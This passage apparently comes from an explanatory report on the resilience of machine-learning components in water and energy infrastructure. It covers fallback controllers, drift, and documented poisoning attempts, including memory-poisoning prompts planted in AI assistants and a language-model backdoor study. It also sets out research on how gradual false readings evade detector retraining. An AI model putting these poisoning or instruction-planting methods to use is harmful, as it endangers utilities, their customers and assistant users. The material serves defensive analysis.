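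The two approaches depend on each other. A technician can read a tank level by hand only if an engineer has fitted a gauge that works without the plant network, and the gauge is useful only if someone on shift knows where it is.

### Handing control to a simpler controller

The Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, is one way to build a fallback. Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes how a complicated controller can run a process while a simple, verified one protects it. It gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used control laws from the older 747.

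The utility's detector controls nothing, so suppose that the utility also has a learned controller that schedules its pumps to use cheap electricity. To protect a tank from overflowing, engineers would proceed as follows:

1. They write a simple controller that stops the inlet pump when the level gets too high, and verify that it works.
2. They calculate the range of levels from which the simple controller can still prevent an overflow, even under the worst conditions.
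3. The learned controller runs the pump, while a separate monitor checks the level at fixed intervals.
4. If waiting for another check could take the tank outside the recoverable range, the monitor hands control to the simple controller at once.
5. The learned controller gets control back only when the level is well inside the range and an engineer has found out why the handover happened.

Let $h_{\max}$ be the overflow level, $r$ the fastest rate at which the tank can fill, $\Delta$ the time between checks, $T$ the time the simple controller needs to stop the flow, and $e$ the largest error in the level reading. The monitor must switch at or below

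$$h_{\text{switch}} = h_{\max} - r(\Delta + T) - e .$$

A tank of 200 square metres with a maximum inflow of 600 cubic metres an hour and no outflow fills at five centimetres a minute. The monitor has to switch at 4.75 metres if the tank overflows at five metres, checks are a minute apart, the flow takes three minutes to stop and the sensor is accurate to five centimetres. A similar calculation sets a lower limit to stop the tank running dry.

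The monitor therefore depends on an accurate reading of the level, a reliable worst-case estimate of the plant's behavior, and the limits of what the simple controller can do, but not on how the learned controller works or whether its data are clean. The learned controller could retrain every night without affecting the proof that the tank will not overflow, so advocates of continued learning could use this design as easily as advocates of fallbacks.

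But the proof depends on its assumptions. If the utility installs a second pump that doubles the maximum inflow, the switching level must fall to 4.55 metres, and a monitor that still uses 4.75 can act too late. An intruder who falsifies the level sensor's readings defeats both the monitor and the learned controller, unless the monitor uses an independent instrument such as a float switch. Slow processes are also harder to protect. A change in chlorine dosing may take hours to reach the sensor, so the safety margin can become so wide that the learned controller rarely runs.

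Simplex enforces a physical limit but does not protect the quality of control. A poisoned controller could waste electricity or wear out the pumps without bringing the tank near its limits. The design also does not work for the anomaly detector, because plant readings do not show when the detector has missed an intrusion. People still have to decide when to switch from a detector or language-model assistant to a fallback.

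### When an update surprises its users

People can compensate for a faulty model if they know when it tends to be wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, showed that an update can make this knowledge out of date. In their experiments, participants repeatedly decided whether to accept a model's recommendation and learned with practice when it was wrong. An update that made the model more accurate overall, but wrong in situations where it used to be right, could make the person and model together perform worse than they would have without the update.

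Suppose an assistant advises the utility's operators on 100 alarms. The old version is right about 80, and all 20 of its mistakes concern pump starts. The operators have noticed this, so they check every pump-start alarm themselves and get them all right. A new version is right about 90. It makes only two mistakes on pump starts but eight on other alarms, where the old version was always right. If the operators keep their habits, they catch the two mistakes but accept the other eight. Eight errors now reach the plant, where none did before, even though the model makes half as many mistakes.

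Bansal and colleagues measure this problem with a compatibility score. Of the cases that the old model $h_1$ got right, it gives the share that the new model $h_2$ also gets right:

$$C = \frac{\#\{h_1 \text{ right and } h_2 \text{ right}\}}{\#\{h_1 \text{ right}\}} .$$

In the example, $C = 72/80 = 90\%$. Accuracy tests alone would not reveal the lost 10%. Bansal and colleagues also propose training more compatible models by adding an extra penalty for errors on cases the old model got right. A heavier penalty generally preserves more of the old behaviour but can reduce accuracy. Compatibility with a poisoned model would be harmful, so engineers should compare the new model with a version they trust.

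The participants were online workers in a simplified game, not trained control-room staff with colleagues and procedures, so the size of the effect at a utility is unknown. But the same mechanism applies however a model is changed. An annual release disrupts operators' expectations once a year, on a date they know, while a model that learns every night can change them gradually and without announcement. A rollback is also an update, and it comes in the middle of an emergency. Before staff rely on a restored version, engineers should tell them how its mistakes differ from those of the version it replaces.

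### Proposals for public policy

A utility can pay for its own gauges and drills, but competition and tight budgets discourage it from keeping idle staff. RAND's *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (2026) proposes government support for a human reserve in essential occupations. The reserve would consist of funded training places, incentives for experienced workers to stay, written procedures, and a pool of people who regularly renew their certification and take part in drills. The commentary cites US states that called retired programmers back to work at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic because unemployment systems still ran on COBOL, an old language that few younger programmers knew. The utility with two spare staff-hours a day would need such a reserve most when its neighbours were also in trouble.

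In *Load-Bearing* (Carnegie Endowment, 3 December 2026), Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky argue more broadly that US infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on cyber threats that they still struggle to manage. They also expect AI to gradually replace workers, which would leave fewer opportunities for people to intervene in real time or reverse course.

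They propose that AI in infrastructure follow established practices for introducing risky technology, starting before designs become too costly to change. They address this proposal to federal and state governments, businesses and other organisations, and believe that current investment in AI is strong enough to cover the cost. Pendleton and colleagues also observe that AI depends on the same electricity, water and telecommunications that it increasingly helps to run. This dependence matters when choosing a fallback, because a grid operator's plan for restoring power could fail in a blackout if it relied on an AI assistant in a distant data centre.

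NIST has started to write guidance on the subject. On 7 April, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced a profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, which will apply NIST's general framework for AI risks. The profile will cover predictable behaviour, explainability, resistance to attack, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation. Its examples include robots with redundant safety systems and simple fail-safe controllers (an arrangement close to Simplex) and optimisation software that degrades gracefully while alerting human supervisors.

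Graceful degradation is narrower than graceful extensibility. Engineers can decide in advance which functions a system gives up and in what order, but an alert to a supervisor helps only if the supervisor has the time, authority and equipment to act on it. The concept note sets no requirements for supervisors' time, authority or equipment. In it, NIST asks operators for examples of use, gaps in guidance and other advice. NIST's *Concept Note* project page, last updated on the day of the announcement, has no draft of the profile.

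Some proposals for resilience would also add machine learning components. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published on 17 November 2026 after four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, calls for making operational resilience a central aim of US AI security policy. Its 18 recommendations cover three areas, including the use of AI for cyber defence in OT. Each new defensive model would need its own fallback and people who know how to work without it.

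### Measuring readiness

Critics object that resilience engineering is hard to measure, and hard to prove wrong because an investigator can attribute any outage to a lack of graceful extensibility and any success to having enough of it. Herrera and colleagues, who work in the field, concede much of this. They report that researchers advocate looking ahead but mostly analyse past events, that most work relies on specific case studies, and that managers need better evidence about which measures improve daily work. Hollnagel based the four abilities on practical reasoning rather than data. The main tool for assessing them, the Resilience Analysis Grid, is a set of questions whose answers describe an organisation at one moment.

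Herrera and colleagues cite a warning from the safety researcher Sidney Dekker that praising flexibility can make front-line operators answerable for safety. A manager could use the theory to excuse a poor detector and blame staff for not coping with it.

An operator can test parts of the approach if it defines success beforehand. PCAST, a council of scientists and engineers that advises the US president, recommended national performance goals that define the minimum viable delivery of essential services. The utility might aim to keep safe chlorine levels and adequate pressure in every district for 72 hours with all its learning components switched off. A drill would then have a clear result, and staff could also record how long they took to notice the fault, who authorised the withdrawal and how many staff-hours remained.

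A few successful drills prove little, however. If a utility passes twelve in a row, one each quarter for three years, the highest failure rate still consistent with that record at 95% confidence is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/12} \approx 22\% .$$

Staff who know the date of a drill also perform better than they would on an ordinary night, so the true rate could be higher. Woods describes how some operators of large digital services deliberately cause small failures during normal operation, then review people's responses without assigning blame. A water company has less freedom to cause failures in its treatment works, but it could withdraw the detector from one shift without notice while a second team monitors the detector's alarms in another room.

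A drill can't reproduce an event that nobody has imagined, but it can show how much capacity would be left to handle one. If utilities recorded their spare staff-hours before incidents, researchers could test the theory by checking whether the utilities with the fewest spare hours later lost the most service.

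## How often learning components have been attacked

The value of a defence against poisoning depends on how often attackers try it. If attacks on the utility's detector come every two years, as in the earlier example, stopping half of them saves 80 point-days a year. If they come every fifty years, it saves only 3.2 point-days a year, about what the utility loses by running on its fixed limits for four hours. If attacks are rare, the case for robust training and certificates weakens more than the case for stored versions and fallbacks, which also help after accidents.

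Nobody has measured that rate. The public record consists of a few cases, mostly from services that accept material from anyone.

### Cases outside infrastructure

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked with the public on Twitter. Users got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. The company apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) but, as PCWorld reported, did not explain how the attack worked. The attack is the best-known example of poisoning, but it may not have been poisoning. Many people believe that users told Tay to "repeat after me" and that it then learned the phrases. If Tay only repeated them, it was following an instruction and had not been poisoned.

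There is better evidence about Gmail, whose spam filter learns partly from users who mark messages as spam or not spam. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018), who worked on Google's defences against abuse at the time, described at least four large attempts to mistrain the filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. Spammers reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam", hoping the filter would learn to let similar mail through. Bursztein does not say whether any attempt succeeded or required repairs to the filter. He recommends limiting how much any one user can contribute to the training data, comparing each new filter with the old one on the same mail, and releasing the new filter only if it correctly sorts a fixed collection of known attacks and normal messages.

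A utility could copy the last two measures, but the first works only with many contributors. Gmail can ignore most of what one user reports because it has many other users, but a utility may have only one level sensor in a tank.

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a case from around 2020. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and traced it to VirusTotal, a service through which companies share suspicious files. Somebody had used a tool that rewrites code automatically to make many versions of one program, then submitted them in a short time. The versions were 74% to 98% alike in code, according to a copy of the case text hosted by Hack Liberty. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, some of them could not even run but were still labelled as that ransomware family. A detector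 trained on such files could learn to associate the wrong features with ransomware. PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning* classifies the case as an incident by an unknown actor. The published summary does not mention any detector that became less accurate or any repair, so the files could also have been somebody's experiment.

Attempts to influence language models have been more openly political. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes how the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, has tried to make AI models repeat propaganda. Researchers at the Atlantic Council later found popular chatbots citing sites linked to the network. But a chatbot can cite a page it has just looked up, so the citations do not show that the network changed any model's parameters. Doing so might not take much material, since in experiments that ExecutiveGov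 also reports, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of different sizes.

### Instructions planted in assistants' memory

The clearest count comes from Microsoft (2026), whose security researchers spent 60 days examining links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, that tried to plant advertising in an assistant's memory. Typically, a company's website had a button for summarising a page with AI. Clicking it opened the assistant with a ready-made request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 companies were real businesses, including one security vendor, and free tools for making such buttons were already available.

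Microsoft counted attempts, so the number of assistants that stored the instruction is unknown. Its researchers say that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases they could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

Memory poisoning does not change the model's parameters. An assistant's answer $y$ depends on its parameters $\theta$, the question $q$ and the set of saved notes $m$:

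$$y = f_\theta(q, m).$$

A planted note $e$ changes only $m$. Once the user deletes it, the assistant works from $f_\theta(q, m \setminus \{e\})$, as if the note had never existed, provided that no other notes derive from it. Poisoned training data changes $\theta$. Each false record shifts many parameters slightly, and other records shift the same parameters, so engineers cannot undo its effect by changing one parameter back. Deleting the record from storage does not change the model, so engineers also have to retrain or correct the model.

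A note is also easier to find because it is ordinary text that a person can read, unlike an autoencoder's parameters. For example, a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot can open the list of saved memories, notice an unfamiliar company described as a trusted source, and remove the entry.

The repair still takes work in a large organisation, because a utility with 500 employees may have 500 separate memories to check. Microsoft suggests searching email and chat records for the links, but the search tool it describes covers at most 30 days of raw data, so a search in December would miss a link that somebody clicked in October. Deleting the note also does not reverse decisions already made, such as a purchase of pumps based on the assistant's biased advice.

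### Attacks on energy and water systems

A limited search of news reports and research papers up to December 2026 found no publicly confirmed poisoning of a learning component in energy or water. It also found none in transport or telecoms, but covered those sectors only in passing. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 23 experts from universities and industry, likewise notes that relatively few attacks on AI have been documented, despite the large research literature on them. It cites studies from 2023 and 2024 which found that attackers overwhelmingly prefer cheaper methods, such as phishing, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers.

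The attack on Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025 shows how much attackers can achieve with such methods. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, a national computer emergency response team, describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms and on a heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers. Every farm had an internet-facing remote-access device that required only a password, and many controllers and other devices behind it still had their factory passwords. The attackers disabled equipment and the grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. Where a supervisory computer's password was not the usual default, the attackers failed to guess it and the computer survived.

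The attackers also reached a smaller heat and power plant. They crossed from a wind farm over a private mobile network and took control of a device that still had its default password. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) says the attackers shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. The plant's operators responded quickly, and none of the 50,000 residents it supplies lost heating. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports that the other attacks were formally attributed to Russia's Federal Security Service in July 2026, but CERT Polska has not attributed this one.

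Attackers also exploited weak passwords in well-known incidents at US water utilities, which Hammer's *The Password Was Still the Factory Default* summarises from government records. In November 2023 attackers reached a pumping-station controller near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, that still had its factory password, and staff ran the station by hand. In January 2024 attackers guessed the password to a control screen in Muleshoe, Texas, and a storage tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes.

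Some recent attackers have used AI as a tool, which is different from attacking a learning component. The security company Dragos studied an intrusion at a water utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico between December 2025 and February 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*, the attackers used a language model to compile lists of default and known passwords for the control system. They got into the utility's office network but failed to breach its operational technology (OT).

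### Why the lack of reports is weak evidence

A poisoning becomes public only if staff notice that something is wrong, trace it to false data and publish what they found. Suppose they notice half of all poisonings, correctly identify a fifth of those, and publish a fifth of the ones they identify. The share $q$ that becomes public is then

$$q = 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.02 .$$

If there have been $N$ poisonings and a fraction $q$ of poisonings become public, the probability that none of the $N$ has become public is $(1-q)^N$. With $q = 0.02$, this probability stays above 5% until $N$ reaches about 150. With $q = 0.5$, it is only 3% for five poisonings. Both values of $q$ are invented, but there are good reasons to expect the real one to be low.

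Staff can easily misread an attack even when it stops a turbine, as happened at the smaller Polish plant. Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, so the plant blamed their engineers and reported the event for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks that day, according to its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. A poisoned detector is harder to notice because it raises fewer alarms and doesn't stop a turbine. If staff do notice the change, drift is the obvious explanation.

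An accidental fault can also be mistaken for an attack. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of about 140 practitioners, one participant described a model that got worse after a single malware family flooded its training data. This looked like poisoning, but a badly configured filter had caused it. Three participants (2.1%) reported an evasion attack. Another participant wrote that workers hired to label training data felt threatened by automation and delayed or sabotaged the work, which would count as poisoning by insiders.

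Investigators also need logs. The Polish attackers reset or damaged the devices they had passed through, and the plant's staff erased further evidence when they reset the controllers to restore service. CERT Polska took more than three months to reconstruct the attack, with help from a router whose older software had kept its event log through a reset. Investigators would also need the old training data and copies of the model to prove poisoning. The EU's AI Act requires providers and operators of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a slow compromise may take longer than that to discover. The Act also does not specify that logs must record what an assistant writes to its memory.

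Reporting duties leave further gaps. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. It has applied since 2 August 2026 but will probably have little effect on infrastructure until the main high-risk duties begin in December 2027. For infrastructure, the Act's definition of a serious incident covers serious and irreversible disruption, so a utility that discovered a poisoned detector before anything else went wrong would probably have nothing to report under that heading. According to The Record, CERT Polska recommends reporting unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks, which is more than NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law, requires.

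Public databases depend on what companies and journalists disclose, and their entries need checking. The AI Incident Database held 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), but that total can't include attacks that nobody noticed. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) gives "over 50 companies" where Microsoft counted 50 prompts from 31 companies. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) checked 253 records of incidents involving AI agents against more detailed sources. They corrected 76, found that the sources contradicted another two, and could not confirm seven.

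### Easier routes, or an unwatched one

One explanation for the lack of cases is that attackers do not need to poison a model to do damage. An intruder who can stop a turbine in a morning gains little by spending a month misleading a detector. Ordinary attacks are also becoming easier. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* reports a warning from US agencies that AI-written scripts greatly reduce the skill and time needed to attack industrial controllers. Wang and colleagues identified 72 incidents in which AI agents caused real-world harm, and 62 of them involved no attacker. They were accidents in which an agent doing its assigned task missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test database shared with a live website.

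The other explanation is that operators are not looking. Google found attempts to mistrain its spam filter when it monitored the feedback, and Microsoft found planted instructions when it searched for them. But anyone can mark an email as "not spam" or put a button on a website, and spammers and advertisers can profit from doing so. An attacker who wants to poison a plant's detector usually has to get into the plant first, so the frequency of attacks on Gmail is a poor guide to how often a waterworks is attacked. Accidents, such as a deleted database, are also easier to notice than poisoning.

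The first explanation is more convincing for attackers who want immediate destruction, and it fits the Polish attack well. It is less convincing for thieves who want to keep taking electricity, or for intruders who want to stay hidden until a crisis, because both would benefit from a detector that misses them and may have time to corrupt one. CERT Polska found suspicious activity at the larger heat and power plant from March 2025, nine months before the attack, though it could not confirm that the same group was responsible throughout. An intruder with access to sensor data for that long could influence several monthly retrainings of a detector. Kravchik and colleagues' laboratory attacks show that such poisoning is possible, but the public evidence cannot show whether anyone has done it outside the laboratory.

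Changing default passwords helps under either explanation, since an intruder who logs in with one can stop a pump or falsify its readings. But as operators close these easy routes, the remaining attackers may find poisoning more attractive.

Investigators could start to measure how often intruders poison training data by checking it after every confirmed intrusion into a plant with a learning component. They would compare the stored data with independent records, such as manual tank readings or electricity bills for the pumps. If 20 such checks found no false data, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 14% of similar intrusions involve poisoning that the checks can detect.

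## How fast models go out of date, and whether poisoning can be told from real change

Nobody knows how often intruders poison a plant's training data, but engineers can measure how quickly a model goes out of date by running an old version on new readings. Freezing a model works only if the operator can approve updates before its accuracy falls too far.

Let $c$ be the number of percentage points of accuracy that a model loses each month after its training data end. If approval takes $L$ months and each release then serves for $T$ months, the loss reaches $c(L+T)$ just before the next release. An operator who can accept a loss of at most $A$ points therefore needs

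$$c \le \frac{A}{L+T}.$$

With $A = 5$, a yearly release that takes three months to approve is fast enough if the model loses no more than a third of a point a month. A monthly release that takes a week to approve is fast enough for losses of up to four points a month.

Even a loss within these limits adds up. On average, the newest training data are nine months old under a yearly release and about three weeks old under a monthly one. At a loss of a third of a point a month, the yearly release performs 2.75 points worse on average, or about 1,000 point-days over a year. The poisoned detector in the earlier example lost 320 point-days, so the yearly release would have to prevent about three such incidents a year to make up the difference. This comparison somewhat understates the case for freezing, because a poisoned detector misses the attack that an intruder is planning, while an outdated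 one misses events that nobody chose.

### Measured rates of decline

The evidence closest to the utility's case comes from a water testbed. Kravchik and colleagues cite work by Zizzo and colleagues on two sets of recordings made there at different times. The plant's signals had drifted so much that a detector trained on the old recordings was useless on the new ones, and retraining solved the problem. Kravchik and colleagues do not say how much the detector's performance fell or how much time separated the recordings, so it is unclear whether a yearly release would have been too slow.

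Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, found signs of much faster change at SWaT, the water-treatment testbed. They left out five attacks because the signals involved behaved differently during the four days of attacks than during the seven days of normal operation. The attacks may have caused some of the difference. If ordinary drift caused it, even a monthly release would be too late for those signals.

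Malware detectors have a longer record. In *TESSERACT* (2019), Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues trained classifiers on Android apps from 2014 and tested them month by month on apps from the next two years. Earlier papers had reported scores of up to 0.99 out of 1, often after mixing old and new apps in both training and testing. When the test apps were all newer than the training apps, scores fell far below that level. Retraining every month recovered part of the loss, but releasing an updated model only once a year would have missed most of that benefit.

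A 2024 experiment helps explain why the fall can be so steep. In *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Yudin, Reddy and colleagues trained Android classifiers that were about 99% accurate on familiar kinds of app but hardly better than guessing on malware families left out of training. If a tenth of new apps came from such families, accuracy would fall to about 94%. But their network-traffic classifiers usually judged traffic from unfamiliar applications correctly, so new data do not always reduce accuracy.

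The malware results are a poor guide to how fast a model of normal pumping goes out of date, because malware authors change their programs to escape detection, while pumps wear out regardless of the detector.

Vela and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested models on 32 datasets from health care, transport, finance and weather. Performance got worse over time in 91% of the model and dataset combinations. Some models declined gradually, while others stayed accurate for a long time and then failed abruptly. A yearly retraining schedule that has worked for several years may therefore fail without warning, and an average monthly rate of decline would not predict when.

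The lockdowns of 2020 caused an abrupt failure of this kind in electricity forecasting. The International Energy Agency reported that full lockdowns reduced electricity demand by 20% or more in several countries. Models trained on earlier years forecast demand as if offices and factories were still open. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2021) found that forecasts for France had much smaller errors when the models kept adjusting to new readings. As with the housing estate, a yearly release would have taken three to 15 months to include the change. A monthly release would have taken one to five weeks, provided a few weeks of data were enough to learn from.

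This is strong evidence for continued learning, but forecasting is an easy case. Data on actual demand arrive within a day and show how wrong the forecast was. They also come from many meters, which no single intruder is likely to control. The utility's detector gets no such correction, because nobody labels the intrusions it misses.

None of these studies followed a detector at a working utility for several years. A utility could measure how fast its own detector goes out of date by keeping each retired version and testing it alongside the current one on each new month of readings, with the same simulated faults added every time. If last year's version catches 88% of the faults and this month's catches 90%, yearly releases are probably frequent enough. The faults should be added to readings that engineers have checked, since poisoned readings would distort the comparison.

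### Poison that looks like drift

If a model has to keep learning, the operator needs a way to accept real change and reject false readings. In three papers between 2020 and 2022, Kravchik and his co-authors tested how well industrial detectors do this and got different results.

The detector is still an autoencoder that retrains on recent readings but discards any that set off an alarm. The simulated intruder controls one sensor, knows everything about the detector, and wants it to ignore a particular later attack, such as a falsely low level reading that makes the controller overfill a tank. To get past the filter, the poisoned readings must change gradually enough to avoid alarms, as readings usually do under drift. They must also leave the detector accurate on normal readings, or false alarms would reveal the intruder.

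In February 2020, Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that such detectors were hard to poison. They could not hide any of ten attacks from the SWaT recordings at full size, but they could hide four after scaling them down to between about 34% and 70% of their original size. One of the four needed no poisoning, because its reconstruction error was already below the alarm threshold, and halving the threshold stopped it. Adding two related signals to the model stopped the other three. They reasoned that physics ties the signals together, so it is hard to train a model to accept a false level without also making it wrong about normal flows and pumps.

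By December 2020, Kravchik and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite result. They tested whether two methods of poisoning could hide seven attacks on water-level sensors. Interpolation moves the false readings from normal values towards the planned attack, in steps as large as the filter allows. The back-gradient method estimates how each false reading would alter the detector's parameters. The table shows how many attacks each method could hide, depending on how many consecutive readings the detector examined together.

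| Readings examined together | Interpolation | Back-gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 10 | 6 | 5 |
| 20 | 6 | 5 |
| 30 | 6 | 4 |

The December successes included two attacks that the February detector, using the same four signals, had resisted. The December paper does not cite the earlier one or explain the difference, but changes in the set-up probably matter. The original recordings contained only the false levels, not the true ones behind them, so Kravchik and colleagues recreated the attacks by altering clean data. In February, one false level had reached 1.8 on a scale where the highest normal reading was 1. In December, no attack moved a level by more than the width of the normal range. The researchers also dropped three attacks on other kinds of sensor. The December successes therefore mean that autoencoders can't be assumed to be resistant in general, but they don't show that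 an intruder could hide the most extreme attacks.

Detectors that examined longer sequences were harder to poison. One attack needed a single false sequence when the detector examined two readings together, but 15 false sequences when it examined 30 readings. Longer sequences lowered accuracy only slightly, from an average detection score over all attacks in the recordings of 0.846 for single readings to between 0.824 and 0.831 for sequences of 10 to 40 readings.

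Two detectors with different sequence lengths were harder to poison together than either was alone. On artificial signals, hiding one attack took eight false sequences against the short-sequence detector, five against the long-sequence one and 62 against both together. Both detectors were autoencoders trained on the same signals, so combining even similar models can make poisoning harder if their sequence lengths differ.

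A lower alarm threshold also helped, because it forced the intruder to take smaller steps. Kravchik and colleagues cut the threshold from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms on the SWaT recordings. But those recordings cover only 11 days, too short to include a change of season or a new housing estate. Over a year, the lower threshold might also reject genuine drift, and the detector would then go out of date despite retraining.

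Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) added data from two water-distribution systems, one simulated and one physical, in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*. Poisoning succeeded in 14 of the 16 combinations of system, method and sequence length. They also tested an intruder who guesses the wrong type of detector. False readings designed for an autoencoder failed in all 70 settings against a convolutional network, a different kind of neural network. However, the reconstruction error on the planned attack still fell by a similar amount, so a patient intruder might continue until it fell far enough.

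Attackers also find it harder to poison a detector in a running plant, because the plant's controllers react to false readings. In a simulated chemical plant, Kravchik and colleagues had to predict these reactions, because otherwise the resulting changes in other signals set off the detector. Four rounds of poisoning also made the plant shut down under smaller manipulations than before, which could reveal the intruder early. Tests on recorded data leave out these reactions and so make poisoning look easier than it is. It is uncertain how much these obstacles protect a water utility, because a tank and two pumps are much easier to predict than a chemical reactor.

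Real drift can also work against the intruder. On the artificial signals, the algorithms could make the detector accept almost any attack if given unlimited time. But in a real plant, other changes would gradually make old poison ineffective, and operators would have more chances to notice a long campaign. None of these obstacles lets the operator tell whether a gradual change is real.

### Separating drift from backdoors before retraining

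Yudin and colleagues tried to tell poisoning from real change in backdoor attacks, where poisoned samples contain a trigger. They assumed that the classifier already has the backdoor and the operator must choose which new samples to use for retraining. Ordinary drift detectors don't help here because they flag both harmless new samples and poisoned ones as unfamiliar.

Their test adds noise to a sample and watches the classifier's output. If the sample contains a trigger, enough noise should damage the trigger and change the output sharply. A harmless but unfamiliar sample should change less, and a familiar one least of all. For each sample, the software replaces some of the most important features with values from other samples, repeats this 100 times, and averages the results. If $\bar{z}_0$ is the output score without noise and $\bar{z}_m$ the average score after replacing $m$ features,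 the measure is

$$100 \times \left| \frac{\bar{z}_m - \bar{z}_0}{\bar{z}_0} \right| .$$

One test on network traffic used Gmail to represent drift because the classifier had never seen it. With 100 features replaced, the score changed by about 225% for poisoned samples, 150% for Gmail and 25–75% for familiar traffic. Across the eight network classifiers, a cut-off of about 140% to 160% separated poisoned samples best. The average change for Gmail fell in the same range, so a filter with that cut-off would probably reject many of the harmless new samples most needed for retraining.

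Results differed in other cases. When Tinba, a family of malicious software, served as the drifting data, its samples behaved like familiar traffic. Poisoned samples still stood out, but an operator could not have learned from the test that anything new had arrived. In the Android tests, poisoned samples produced the largest changes, and drifting samples also produced much larger changes than familiar apps did.

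An older method that looks only for poisoned samples did worse when drift was present. It detected 96% of poisoned network samples but had an overall error rate of 32%, mostly because it rejected harmless traffic. On Gmail, the error rate rose to 72%. Yudin and colleagues describe their results as preliminary, and simulated drift by leaving applications and malware families out of training rather than following a network over time.

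The test also depends on a trigger that noise can damage. An intruder who slowly lowers the readings from one of the utility's level sensors plants no trigger. Each false reading resembles its neighbours, and noise would affect it much as it would a genuine one. The method might therefore help a supplier that trains a malware classifier on outside samples, but it would not stop the gradual poisoning that Kravchik and colleagues studied.

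### What a learner can guarantee

Better filters may yet appear, which raises the question of how much any of them could achieve. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, give part of the answer. They study a family of methods that learn from one batch of data after another and penalise each new model for moving away from the previous one. If $w_{t-1}$ is the previous model and $F_t(w)$ is the average error of a model $w$ on the new batch, the next model $w_t$ is the $w$ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

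$$F_t(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(w - w_{t-1})^{\top} H_t\,(w - w_{t-1}).$$

The first term rewards a good fit to the new batch, and the second penalises distance from the old model. The matrix $H_t$ sets the strength of the penalty, which can differ between parameters. With no penalty, the model fits only the latest batch. As the penalty grows without limit, the model stops changing, so freezing the model is an extreme case of the same rule.

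Suppose the model is a single number, the utility's estimate of normal night flow, and each month's batch is one measured average $y_t$. The rule then reduces to

$$w_t = c_t\, w_{t-1} + (1 - c_t)\, y_t ,$$

where $c_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the penalty. If $c_t = 0.9$, the old estimate is 40 cubic metres an hour and the new measurement is 50, the next estimate is 41.

Hu and Duan classify attacks by frequency, size and shift. Frequency is the number of batches that the attacker poisons. An attack is frequent if this number grows in proportion to the total number of batches, and infrequent if it stays below a fixed number however long learning continues. Size is the attacker's budget for each poisoned batch. The budget is unbounded if it grows at least in proportion to the total, and bounded if it grows more slowly. Shift is whether the false data have a different average from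 the true data or only add noise around the same average. The table shows whether the model's error can be guaranteed to shrink towards zero as learning continues.

| Frequency | Size | Shifted average | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Yes | None in general |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Yes or no | None in general |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Yes or no | Yes, with a check on successive updates |
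| Frequent | Bounded | No | Yes, with faster convergence from an adjusted penalty |

The first row describes the patient intruder, and a short calculation proves it. Let $w^*$ be the true night flow, and suppose the attacker adds the same amount $\Delta$ to every month's measurement. Let $m_t$ be the average error of the estimate after month $t$. Each update keeps a share $c_t$ of the old error and adds a share $1 - c_t$ of the false shift, so

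$$m_t = c_t\, m_{t-1} + (1 - c_t)\, \Delta .$$

Subtracting $\Delta$ from both sides gives $m_t - \Delta = c_t\,(m_{t-1} - \Delta)$. After $T$ months,

$$m_T = \Delta + \Bigl(\prod_{t=1}^{T} c_t\Bigr) (m_0 - \Delta).$$

If the product shrinks to zero, the error approaches $\Delta$ and the attacker achieves the whole shift. The defender can prevent this by making the penalty so strong that the product does not shrink to zero. But then part of the initial error $m_0$ also remains forever, even without an attack, so no choice of penalties avoids both problems.

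If the true flow is 40, the starting estimate is correct, the false shift is 5 and $c_t = 0.9$, the estimate reaches 43.6 after a year and 45.0 after five years. A stronger penalty would slow this rise, but it would slow the response to a new housing estate by the same amount.

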